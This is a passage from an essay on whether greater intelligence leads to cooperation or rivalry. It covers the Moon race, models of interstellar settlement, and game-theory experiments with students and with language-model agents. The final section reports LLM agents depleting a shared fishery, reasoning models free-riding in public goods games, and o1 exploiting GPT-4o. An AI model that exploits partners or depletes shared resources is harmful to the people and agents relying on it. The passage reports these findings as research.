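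By September 1963 Kennedy had doubts about the landing. On a tape released by JFK Library (2011), he asked Webb why they should "spend that kind of dough" on it and worried that it would look like a stunt unless it had a military use. Two days later he proposed to the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. Congress responded by forbidding NASA to spend money on a joint landing without congressional consent. The politicians who funded Apollo mostly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, though many of the people who built it surely wanted to explore the Moon for its own sake.

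The Soviet Union had the same incentive to win, but its engineers also competed with one another. Sergei Korolev, its chief rocket designer, fell out with the leading engine builder, Valentin Glushko, over which fuel to use, and Glushko refused to make the engines for Korolev's Moon rocket. Korolev had to turn to a firm that made aircraft engines, while other design bureaus competed with his for the same money. The rocket flew four times between 1969 and 1972 and failed each time. Soviet engineers were hardly less able than American ones, but their government never made them agree on one plan.

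### After the race

NASA received 4.4 per cent of federal spending in 1966 and about 1 per cent in 1976. The fall began three years before the first landing, partly because NASA had finished its most expensive construction work and partly because of the Vietnam War. Winning the race to the Moon then removed the main reason to continue. In 1970 NASA cancelled three further landings, having already stopped ordering Saturn V rockets.

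American presidents proposed returning to the Moon in 1989 and 2004, when the country had no serious rival in space. Congress gave the first plan almost no money, and the government dropped the second in 2010 after years of tight budgets. The current programme, Artemis, has a rival in China, which plans to land astronauts before 2030 and has tested a lander on Earth. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a return to the Moon by 2028, and American officials often say they want to arrive before China. Four astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026 without landing. Under NASA's plan from that February, another crew will practise docking with the new landers in Earth orbit in 2027, and the first landing will follow in 2028.

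Competition between the United States and China only partly explains their Moon programmes. Congress kept funding the American rocket and capsule after 2010 largely because they provided jobs in many states, and China's robotic Moon missions belong to a programme that began in 2004, before there was much talk of a race. Neither country is spending on anything like the scale of Apollo, and NASA now receives less than half a per cent of the federal budget.

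Most other activity in space has had different motives. NASA launched the two Voyager probes to the outer planets in 1977, after the race was over, and later spent about $10 billion on the James Webb Space Telescope. The United States and Russia have kept crews together on the International Space Station since 2000. SpaceX owns most of the working satellites in orbit and uses them to sell internet access. It has also made launches much cheaper by reusing its rockets.

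Rivalry explains the journeys to the Moon much better than it explains activity near the Earth, which scientists and customers have their own reasons to pay for. Rivalry may also matter less as costs fall. Only a superpower competing with a rival is likely to pay more than $20 billion for a landing, but a university might pay for one if better technology cut the price to $20 million.

### How cheap could settlement become?

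Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that an advanced civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach using a small share of its resources. They assume that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything that exists in nature and automate any task. A one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns, so they think a machine of about 30 grams could land on an asteroid and build copies of itself.

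Their plan starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into orbit around the Sun, where it becomes mirrors that provide power for more mining. Because each round of mining powers a larger one, Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four. The mirrors then power fixed launchers, so a probe needs to carry fuel only for slowing down at its destination.

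The energy needed to launch a probe of mass m at speed v is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. A probe that brakes with a fusion engine weighs 15 tonnes at launch. At 80 per cent of the speed of light, γ is 1.67 and the probe needs 9 × 10²⁰ joules, about as much energy as humanity now uses in a year and a half. Armstrong and Sandberg send two probes to each of 762 million galaxies, which brings the total to 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. After losses, the mirrors and launchers deliver a sixth of the Sun's output, and at that rate the launches take six hours.

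| Engine for braking | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Time to power the launches, 30-gram machine | Time to power the launches, 500-tonne machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 940 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,400 years |

The last column uses the weight of a self-copying probe that an engineer designed in 1980. Even these times are short for a civilisation that might last millions of years, so the argument doesn't depend on the probe being tiny. It is more sensitive to dust, since a speck weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram could destroy a probe at the highest speed. The number of probes needed for one to arrive rises exponentially with the density of the dust. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate 31 for the farthest galaxies. If the dust were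 ten times as dense, the same formula would give the tenth power of that, or roughly 700 trillion. They accept that it would then be hard to get beyond our small group of galaxies.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that humanity has "a collective burning desire" to settle the universe so that they can work out the engineering. They don't think this is likely, and they drop the assumption when they discuss motives. Some people would want to spread happiness or a religion, while others would want to escape from whoever was in charge. A government might launch probes first to stop both groups, and a civilisation that wanted nothing from other galaxies might still occupy them before a rival could. The universe would remain unsettled only if every group able to launch probes held back.

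Settling space therefore needs less agreement than refraining from it. A group that controlled only a millionth of the Sun's output, which is still about 20 million times as much power as all of humanity uses today, could power the fission launches in 56 years. Cortés also needed only a small part of his society to act with him, although he depended on local allies and a self-copying probe would not. On this account, greater intelligence would make expansion easier by reducing the resources it requires, but would not require anyone to agree on its purpose.

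### Selection at the frontier

The economist Robin Hanson asked which settlers would lead such an expansion if nobody controlled it. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, assumes that settlers differ in their values, that each colony makes its own decisions and that an empty star system belongs to whoever arrives first. A colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" towards other stars. The number of new colonies it can expect is

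G = R/(C × A)

where R is the resources the colony has gathered, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive. If G is below 1, the line dies out. If it is above 1, the colonists could have left a little sooner, with fewer seeds, and got ahead of their competitors. Hanson concludes that at the very front G must be exactly 1, so that each colony spends everything it has gathered on producing one successor.

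Suppose that colonies can afford ten seeds after 30 years and twice as many for every further ten years they wait. The seeds fly ten light years at half the speed of light, and one in ten survives:

| Years before launch | Seeds | Expected survivors | Average advance (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 25%, until the line dies out |
| 30 | 10 | 1 | 20% |
| 40 | 20 | 2 | 17% |
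| 100 | 1,280 | 128 | 8% |

After 1,200 years, colonists who always leave after 30 years are 240 light years from home, while those who stay for a century each time are 100 light years away. The slower group has had time to build something worth keeping, but the faster group is at the frontier. Some of the faster group's descendants fall behind and fill the stars there, and Hanson expects them to inherit the habit of hurrying. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks, because settlers use up whatever supports fast growth and move on.

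Interstellar settlement in Hanson's model is a collective action problem. The settlers as a group might prefer to slow down and live well, but any colony that did so would lose the next star to one that didn't. In Turchin's theory competition favours cooperation, but in Hanson's model a colony wins by arriving first, so selection favours the colonies that move fastest.

Hanson says that his model leaves out some important possibilities. A slower wave of settlers with different values might follow the first and use what it left behind. Colonies might also agree on property rights. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

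Armstrong and Sandberg object that selection needs many generations, such as the 24 in 1,200 years in the example. Their own probes fly straight to their destinations, so two or three launches are enough to reach every star, and the last colony could have much the same aims as the first. Dust may determine which account is more realistic. There will be few generations and little selection if space is clear enough for long flights, but dust that forces settlers to make short hops would allow enough generations for Hanson's process to work.

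There could still be a race even if settlement took few generations. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) studied two groups that start from the same place and want the same stars. Travelling faster takes more energy, so the group with more resources wins unless the other surprises it. But a group can lose by launching too early. In one of his examples, a group uses most of a solar system's resources to reach a star 200 light years away and arrives in 240 years. A weaker group, which would have needed 361 years to go directly, first settles nearby systems, uses their resources to launch faster probes and arrives in 214. Over a billion light years, it would be worth waiting a year to make the probes faster by a billionth of the speed of light.

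Sandberg concludes that even the fastest useful probes would use only a small share of the resources within reach, and he doubts that settlement has to be very wasteful. This weakens Hanson's claim about waste, but not his view that competition would decide who settles where. Sandberg also warns that nobody could enforce an agreement over such distances, so bad rules at the start could still lead to great losses.

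### One government or many rivals

A single authority could prevent the race that Hanson describes. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists this among the advantages of a singleton, which it defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a powerful AI system. It could even be a moral code, if everyone followed it and had reason to punish those who didn't.

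By Bostrom's definition, a world government on Earth is not a singleton if there are independent colonies within reach. To be one, it would have to set the terms of settlement before the settlers could ignore it. A government that did so would have no rival to overtake it if it governed badly, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. The officials who scrapped the Ming fleet were in a similar position at sea, although European ships eventually reached China.

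Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not, partly because people have moved from bands to states and then to international organisations. But if Turchin is right, much of this growth came from competition between neighbours, so it is weak evidence about whether the last few powers would unite. Those powers also have nuclear weapons, so one of them could not simply conquer the rest.

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expansion into space could push people towards an authoritarian world state, and that independent colonies would become dangerous rivals to Earth. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, a review of the book, explains that his argument rests on "anarchy", the lack of a higher authority that can settle disputes. He also expects attack to be much easier than defence in space. According to The Space Review, the dangers he lists include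 wars between worlds and deliberate attacks with asteroids.

Britain's American colonies show that settlers can turn against the country they came from. A colony on Mars would also face a commitment problem, because the technology that pushes an asteroid away from a planet could be used to aim one at it. Earth and Mars might both prefer peace, but neither could easily prove that it would never use this weapon. An essay in Nautilus that draws on Deudney's work concludes that spreading through the universe could make human extinction more likely.

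Critics think Deudney's case is too gloomy. An article in *The Space Review* argues that settlements near Earth could help with some threats and would leave survivors after others. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls the picture of a war of all against all "largely flawed and unpersuasive". A Martian colony would probably depend on spare parts from Earth for a long time, and attacking Earth during that time would be suicidal. Messages between the planets take minutes, so diplomats could negotiate and inspectors could report what they found. Deudney's case is strongest for a later period, when colonies can survive on their own but are still close enough to do harm.

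Interstellar conquest might hardly be worth the effort. Sandberg assumes that nobody can seize a settled system, because the defenders could use up its resources before the invaders took control. Cortés took over an empire's system for collecting tribute, but an interstellar conqueror might find nothing left to collect. If so, Turchin's mechanism stops working, because no society can spread its institutions by defeating others. Carneiro's Amazon villagers, who could also avoid conquest, did not form states.

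### A question that takes 200 years

No signal travels faster than light. Two settlements a distance d apart must therefore wait at least 2d/c between a question and its answer:

| Distance | Shortest wait for an answer |
|---|---|
| Earth to the Moon | 2.6 seconds |
| Earth to Mars | 6 to 45 minutes |
| The Sun to the nearest other star, 4.2 light years | 8.4 years |
| 100 light years | 200 years |
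| Across the Milky Way, about 100,000 light years | 200,000 years |

Slow letters weakened the East India Company's control of its employees, but Spain held the Philippines even though an exchange of letters with Manila could take two years. That is about the longest delay any large state has managed. A government that could tolerate the same delay and sent its messages at the speed of light could rule everything within one light year, which isn't far enough to reach a second star.

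Enforcement would be slower still. Suppose two settlements 100 light years apart agree to limit their growth, and one breaks the agreement. The other finds out after a century. If it then sends a fleet at half the speed of light, the fleet arrives 300 years after the breach. By then, a settlement growing by 1 per cent a year is about 20 times its original size. Both sides know this from the start, so they have little reason to rely on the agreement.

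More intelligence can shorten the time people take to decide what to say, but not the time a message takes to arrive. An AI system that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person would do as much thinking in 200 years as we do in 200,000, and both settlements could change their minds many times before the reply arrived.

More intelligent settlers might also understand one another well enough to predict an answer instead of waiting for it. They could leave home with the same rules, perhaps built into the AI systems that run each colony. Shared rules seem to be the first view's most promising answer to the delay. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, the guest likewise suggests deciding some things for all our descendants before they become too dispersed to coordinate. But the rules would have to survive for thousands of years among settlers who could profit by changing them, with nobody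 nearby to enforce them.

Very long lives would make the delay easier to bear. For someone who lived 10,000 years, a 200-year wait would take up about the same share of life as 19 months does for us. That might allow a loose federation of nearby stars, but a reply from the far side of the galaxy would still take 20 such lifetimes.

Competition could therefore spread people or their machines across millions of galaxies without producing a civilisation that spans more than a few neighbouring stars. The total population might be far greater than that of any empire, but each settlement would govern itself. Within a solar system, where a reply to a message takes hours at most, conflicting interests could still be what limits a civilisation's growth. Between distant stars, even settlements that wanted to act together would have to wait centuries to learn whether the others had done their part.

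## Experiments with people: do more intelligent groups cooperate more?

We can't rerun the Ming voyages with more intelligent ministers, but we can test whether more intelligent groups cooperate more. Several teams have put people who did well on a reasoning test in one group and people who did less well in another, had both groups play the same game, and compared how much they cooperated. The game was nearly always the prisoner's dilemma.

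### When cooperation pays

Two players each choose, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting brings more points whatever the other player does, so in a single round, two selfish players who reason correctly will both defect. They are in the same position as the neighbours on the potholed road.

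Repetition changes this. Suppose that after each round there is a chance δ of another, and that both players cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good. A player who keeps cooperating expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects at once gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later one, so he expects 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

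| Chance of another round | Points from cooperating | Points from defecting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 |

Cooperation can last above the threshold, but it may never start, because a player who expects his partner to defect every time should do the same.

Intelligence might help people either cooperate or defect. In *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*, Collins quotes the view that it helps defectors more, because they need to deceive people. He cites as counterevidence a study that found more cooperation at universities with higher test scores.

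### Comparing universities

In *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, the economist Garett Jones (2008) analysed 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments that researchers had run at universities between 1959 and 2003. He compared the cooperation rate in each experiment with the university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in the average score. Jones suggests that more intelligent groups are more patient and perceptive, two qualities that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had recommended to people who want cooperation.

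Universities with high scores differ from others in many ways, which weakens this comparison. Their students may be richer, for example, or may have grown up among people who kept their promises. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, point out that any such difference could have produced the correlation. A university's average score is also a poor guide to the few dozen students who took part in an experiment.

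Two older studies tested the players' own intelligence. Segal and Hershberger (1999) had twins play 100 rounds against each other and found a correlation of 0.31 between a pair's average IQ and how often both cooperated. The fact that twins have special reasons to be kind to each other doesn't explain why the brighter pairs cooperated more. Terhune (1974) found a correlation of only 0.1 over 150 rounds, which could easily have been due to chance.

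### Sorting students by reasoning score

Proto and colleagues made a better comparison. Students at the University of Warwick first took a Raven test, in which they completed visual patterns. Two days later, those who had scored above the median played in one session and the rest in another. The researchers did not tell the students how they had been grouped, and only one or two of the about 100 asked afterwards had guessed. The groups were otherwise reasonably similar.

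The participants played for 45 minutes, with a new anonymous partner in each game. Each player earned 48 units in a round if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average.

Both groups cooperated at about the same rate at first, and a clear difference took roughly 20 rounds to appear. The higher-scoring group eventually cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time, and the lower-scoring group about 40 per cent. The higher scorers do not seem to have been nicer people, since they started out about as cooperative as the others and were no more likely to say afterwards that they had cooperated because it was right or made them feel good.

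The researchers then tried other games. In the Stag Hunt, two players get 48 each if both hunt a stag. A player who hunts a hare gets 25 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players have to agree on one of two options. The player who prefers the chosen option gets 48 and the other gets 25, but both get nothing if they disagree. The fair solution is to take turns. A third game added a compromise that paid each player 48, but a player who insisted on their own way could get 52.

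| Game | Immediate effect of breaking a working arrangement | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 75% chance of another round | Gain of 2 | Large |
| Battle of the Sexes with a compromise | Gain of 4 | Higher scorers compromised more often |
| Stag Hunt | Loss of 23 | None worth mentioning |
| Battle of the Sexes | Loss of at least 25 | Same earnings, though higher scorers took turns more often |

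Intelligence made a large difference to cooperation when players had to give up a small gain now to protect a larger one later. When breaking an arrangement left players worse off immediately, both the more and less intelligent groups kept to it.

### Mistakes that spread

Most of the lower scorers knew how to cooperate but were worse at keeping it up. Proto and colleagues looked at what players did just after both had cooperated. A player who defects at that point gains 2 units, but loses 23 in each later round if the partner retaliates. None of the usual strategies for the game includes this move, so the researchers counted it as an error. Across all their long prisoner's dilemmas, players made this error about 2.5 per cent of the time, and those with lower Raven scores made it more often. Intelligence had no significant effect on comparable errors in the Stag Hunt or the ordinary Battle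 of the Sexes.

Small differences of this kind add up over several rounds. If two cooperating players each slip in 1 per cent of rounds, they will get through three rounds without a slip 94 per cent of the time. If each slips in 5 per cent of rounds, the figure falls to 74 per cent. A slip can also provoke retaliation, and players who have had a bad experience may be warier of their next partner.

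Calling these defections errors is partly interpretation, because the researchers could see what players did but not what they intended. Some players may have wanted the extra 2 units and hoped that the game would end before their partner could respond. But the players' choice of strategy also suggests misjudgement. In the last five games, an estimated 44 per cent of the lower-scoring group always defected, compared with 4 per cent of the higher-scoring group. Always defecting earned the lower scorers about 29 units a round, while conditional cooperation, such as cooperating until the partner defects, would have earned about 36 against the same partners. However, the players could not see these averages.

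Someone who chose the best strategy could expect about 36 units a round when playing with the lower scorers and 47 with the higher scorers. Much of the benefit of intelligence therefore came from having intelligent partners, as Garett Jones's account of national prosperity would suggest.

Personality mattered less in the long run. In sessions that grouped people by agreeableness, the more agreeable group cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the difference soon shrank. More conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because some of them were too cautious to risk trusting a stranger.

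### A shorter future

The higher scorers' advantage largely disappeared when Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50 per cent. Cooperation was low in both groups, except in one of the higher-scoring sessions. This is surprising at first sight, because the chance of another round was still far above the threshold for these payoffs, which is (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 0.08.

The threshold assumes that each player is sure the other will start by cooperating. If he isn't, he has to weigh two risks. Offering cooperation to someone who always defects costs 13 units, because he gets 12 instead of 25 in the first round. Defecting on someone who would have cooperated throughout costs much more, but how much depends on how long the game lasts:

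| Chance of another round | Cost of trusting a defector | Cost of defecting on a cooperator | Share of cooperators needed to make trust worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 13 | 67 | 16% |
| 50% | 13 | 21 | 38% |

The last column is the first cost divided by the sum of the two costs. In the shorter games, an estimated 40 per cent of the higher scorers and 23 per cent of the lower scorers ended up using cooperative strategies. For the higher scorers, trusting and defecting paid about equally well. The lower scorers were mostly right to defect, given who they were playing with. So intelligence helped a great deal when the games were long enough to make trust a good bet, but much less in the shorter games.

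### Mixing the groups

People of different abilities usually have to deal with one another. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) repeated the longer game with 214 participants in Heidelberg. Half played in separate groups, as at Warwick, and half in mixed groups.

The separate groups diverged again, though less than at Warwick. The share of lower scorers who always defected fell from more than 40 per cent at the start to a little over 20 per cent. Results differed between the two universities, so none of these cooperation rates can be assumed to be typical of a given level of intelligence.

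Mixing higher and lower scorers raised cooperation and earnings overall, but not for everyone. Over the first 20 games, lower scorers grouped together earned 5.6 units a round less than people in mixed groups, while higher scorers grouped together earned 2.5 units more. The higher scorers' advantage then faded, but the lower scorers grouped together stayed behind. Lower scorers were quicker to learn to cooperate in mixed groups, partly because people who had met cooperative partners were more likely to start by cooperating.

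They also met stricter partners, as higher scorers were less likely to return to cooperation after a partner's defection in mixed groups than among themselves. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players switch to whichever strategy is doing best. Forgiving a defection is worthwhile if the partner will then cooperate reliably. If the partner makes frequent mistakes, forgiveness is less worthwhile, and harsher strategies spread. In the model, only the strategy of always defecting survives if the error rate is high enough. Errors in Heidelberg were much too rare for that, and they became rarer with practice.

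These results support the first view, because they suggest that a society can benefit from having some clever people even if not everyone is clever. The other players learned from the cleverer ones, though the cleverer players did worse in the early games as a result.

### When people know who is cleverer

The players in these experiments knew nothing about their partners' ability. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2023), Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told some pairs how their test scores compared. Overall cooperation then fell in the prisoner's dilemma. The more able players cooperated less, and their partners more often got the lowest payoff after trying to cooperate.

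This may have been distrust rather than greed, since a player who expects his partner to make mistakes has less reason to cooperate. The Battle of the Sexes provides clearer evidence of an attempt to dominate. The more able players tried to force their preferred option on their partners when the less favoured player could get 25 units, but disclosure did not significantly disrupt coordination when he could get only 12. Lambrecht and colleagues suspect that less able players were less willing to give in when they had more to lose, and that this discouraged the more able players from trying to dominate.

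When people know they differ in ability, a group can lose some of the benefit of having able members. In ordinary life people form some impression of how clever others are, so the anonymous experiments may overstate how much intelligence helps.

### Competition between groups

The rival view also predicts that people cooperate more within a group when it competes with another, and experiments can test this. Suppose four people can each put money into a fund, which doubles it and shares it equally among them. Each pound a member puts in returns only 50p to him, so he keeps it. Now suppose the group competes for a prize worth £10 to each member, and every extra pound in the fund raises its chance of winning by 6 percentage points. Each pound now gets him 50p from the fund and, on average, 60p from the better chance of winning, so he contributes.

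In *Between-group competition and human cooperation* (2009), the biologists Mikael Puurtinen and Tapio Mappes report an experiment in which people contributed more to their own group when it was competing with another. Competition also made participants feel more anger and guilt when someone failed to contribute. This supports part of Turchin's theory. But because the change happened within a single session, the experiment shows how competition alters people's incentives and feelings, not how conquest spreads institutions over centuries.

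Cooperation of this kind can be wasteful. Klaus Abbink and colleagues (2010) had teams compete for a prize by spending money that only improved their chances of winning. The teams spent far more than selfish players would be expected to, and spent even more when members could punish one another for holding back. Like the subjects of Hoffman's warring kings, the players would have been better off if both sides had spent less. These experiments did not compare groups of different intelligence, so they don't show whether more intelligent people would need less competition to cooperate, or would notice sooner that a contest was wasting their money.

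### What the players could not do

One limitation of these experiments is that students at one university vary much less in ability than the minds people might one day have to deal with, though researchers have since tried similar games with language models. A more important limitation is that the experimenters had already solved many of the problems that real societies face. They enforced the rules, reported every move accurately and gave both players the same power. A player in the prisoner's dilemma could punish a defector by defecting in return, but a Mesopotamian farmer who stopped digging a canal because one lineage had not turned up would also have punished everyone else who used it.

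Within those conditions, the experiments of Proto and his colleagues are good evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate where their long-run interests already favour it, but not that intelligence creates such interests. The power to conquer can remove them. Suppose that, in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects on a cooperator gains control of him and takes 5 points in every later round. Attacking is then worth 5/(1 − δ) and cooperating 3/(1 − δ), so attacking is better whatever the chance of another round. If that chance is 75 per cent, attacking brings 20 points and cooperating 12. The difference grows as the player expects more rounds, so a player with the foresight that kept the Warwick students cooperating would have a stronger reason to attack.

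## Experiments with AI agents: does better reasoning bring cooperation?

With AI agents, researchers can come close to changing intelligence while keeping everything else the same, which was not possible with history or the experiments with students. They can put a weaker and a stronger model into the same situation, repeat it a hundred times, and sometimes switch one model's reasoning on or off. An agent in these experiments is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which reads a description of its situation (the prompt) and makes one decision after another. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering.

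The comparison does not perfectly isolate ability. Companies also train their models to be helpful in different ways, so two models can differ in their habits too. Language models have also learned from texts about games such as the prisoner's dilemma, so a good answer may come from memory.

### A lake shared by five agents

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim. In its fishery version, five copies of one model play fishermen who share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit, but the fishery collapses if fewer than five tons are left. Afterwards the agents see one another's catches and can talk. A run lasts at most 12 months. The prompt gives each agent the goal of earning as much as it can for itself over many months.

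If the lake holds h tons and the agents catch x tons between them, next month it holds

min(100, 2(h − x))

The stock therefore stays level as long as the agents catch no more than half of it, which is 10 tons each from a full lake. If each agent instead tries to catch 12 tons a month, the stock falls to 80 tons, then to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month. Each has then caught 32 tons, whereas 10 tons a month would have brought 120 over the year.

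Eight of the 16 models in the fishery emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Only five sustained the fish stock for the full year in at least one run. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o did so in all five of their runs, Claude 3 Opus in three, Qwen-110B in two and GPT-4 in one. Piatti and colleagues also presented the same problem as a shared pasture and as a polluted river. The models did worse in those versions although the arithmetic was identical, and even GPT-4o, the best of them, lasted the year in only 53 per cent of runs across all three versions.

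Most of these failures look like failures of understanding. When the researchers told the agents how much each could take before the stock would shrink, the resource lasted four months longer on average. Models that gave better answers to simple questions about the lake also made its stock last longer. This supports the first view. Even a selfish agent needs the lake, so one that can look ahead has a reason to hold back, as the students had in the longer games at Warwick.

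Communication also reduced overuse. Four of the more successful models overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they could not talk to each other. Their conversations were mostly negotiation, and the agents usually settled on a limit at or below the sustainable catch.

These models are now old, and *Kant-Q* (2026) suggests that managing the fishery never required much intelligence. Its agents are simple learning programs that look for the catch that would be best if everyone took the same amount. The simulation has 11 possible stock levels and eight possible catches, so each program needs to learn only a table of 88 numbers. After training, the programs kept the fish stock from collapsing for all 12 months and caught the maximum of 120 tons each.

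A rule of this kind works well when everyone follows it. In another GovSim experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined them. The newcomer used the same model but was prompted to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent. The newcomer had missed the earlier conversations, which may explain part of the fall, but it was no less intelligent than the others.

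### Reasoning models that kept their points

A public goods game is a harder test, because free-riding always pays in a single round. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave each of four players 100 points to keep or contribute. As in the earlier example of a shared fund, the game doubled the contributions and divided them equally. The researchers ran the game 100 times for each model and did not say what the player should aim for:

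| Company | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96% | o1: 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23% | R1: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99% | The same model with extended thinking: 93% |

Since o1 and GPT-4o differ in more than reasoning, Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o with and without reasoning. It contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 33 per cent of the time when it first wrote out 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer had a similar effect.

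Reasoning clearly lowered contributions in three of the four model families, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for free-riding. DeepSeek's V3 seldom contributed even when it did not use reasoning, and Claude nearly always contributed even when it did. Which company had trained the model mattered at least as much as whether the model used reasoning.

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, so Li and Shirado also had groups of four agents play ten rounds, telling them only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of GPT-4o agents kept cooperating at a very high rate, while groups of o1 agents cooperated about 20 per cent of the time and earned less than a fifth as much. In groups with two agents of each model, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of it. GPT-4o then contributed less, and cooperation fell below 50 per cent.

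In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a longer game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60 per cent before its members shared it equally. With all seven agents in one pool, each token an agent contributed returned only about 0.23 tokens to that agent. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. The prompt again included no goal.

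The four simpler models contributed between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama 3.3). People had contributed 18.3 in an earlier experiment. The reasoning models contributed less, with o1-mini giving 5.4 tokens and o1-preview 9.2. For one of its choices, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

In the same study, however, OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more when it was set to reason more. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest of its three reasoning settings to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. The last figure is weak evidence because it comes from a single run, but this is one of the few comparisons in which the model stayed the same and only the amount of reasoning changed.

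### What newer models do

A year later, the difference between reasoning and simpler models had largely disappeared in one-shot games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four such games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a small Qwen model defected nearly every time, and Gemini did so both with and without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers suspect that companies now train even their simpler models on text written by reasoning models.

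The prompt told each agent to maximise its own points, and defecting is the correct way to do that in a one-shot dilemma, so these results don't show that newer models are greedier. Some of GPT-4o's cooperation was a mistake by this standard. In several cases it worked out that one option was always better and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

Newer reasoning models often cooperate when the game gives them a reason to. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 91 per cent of the time with a generous partner and 18 per cent with one that tried to exploit them. They adjusted to the partner's behaviour more than models without reasoning did. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the prompt for a prisoner's dilemma included a score for how similar the two players were. Six of the nine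 models always defected at a score of 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, presumably because a similar partner is likely to make the same choice. This effect was much harder to get with more than two players.

Other models cooperate whether or not there is a reason to. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a game in which a group pays to avert a possible loss. Most models contributed roughly their fair share at every level of risk, even when there was no risk and paying had no benefit. Their contributions in the high-risk rounds, seen alone, could be mistaken for foresight.

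Larger models are not reliably more or less cooperative either. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that final contributions to a public good fell from 100 per cent to zero as model size increased in one generation of Qwen models, but rose from 48 to 79 per cent in the previous generation. Small changes in the set-up can matter even more. When Llama 4 Scout answered without reasoning in one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), it cooperated 99 per cent of the time when shown the last three rounds and never when shown the last five.

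The newest models in these studies are Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, and companies have released stronger ones since. For models of that generation, the evidence suggests that better reasoning makes agents respond more closely to their incentives and instructions. It does not support a general rule that better reasoning makes them selfish.

### Why agents fail to cooperate

An agent may fail to cooperate because it does not understand the situation, because it understands but pursues its own payoff, or because its prompt tells it to be selfish. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment that removes any selfish reason to withhold information. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each starts with some of 100 pieces of information and needs particular pieces from the others to complete its tasks. Sending a piece costs nothing, the sender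 keeps a copy, and a public list shows who has what. The prompt tells every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole group's revenue.

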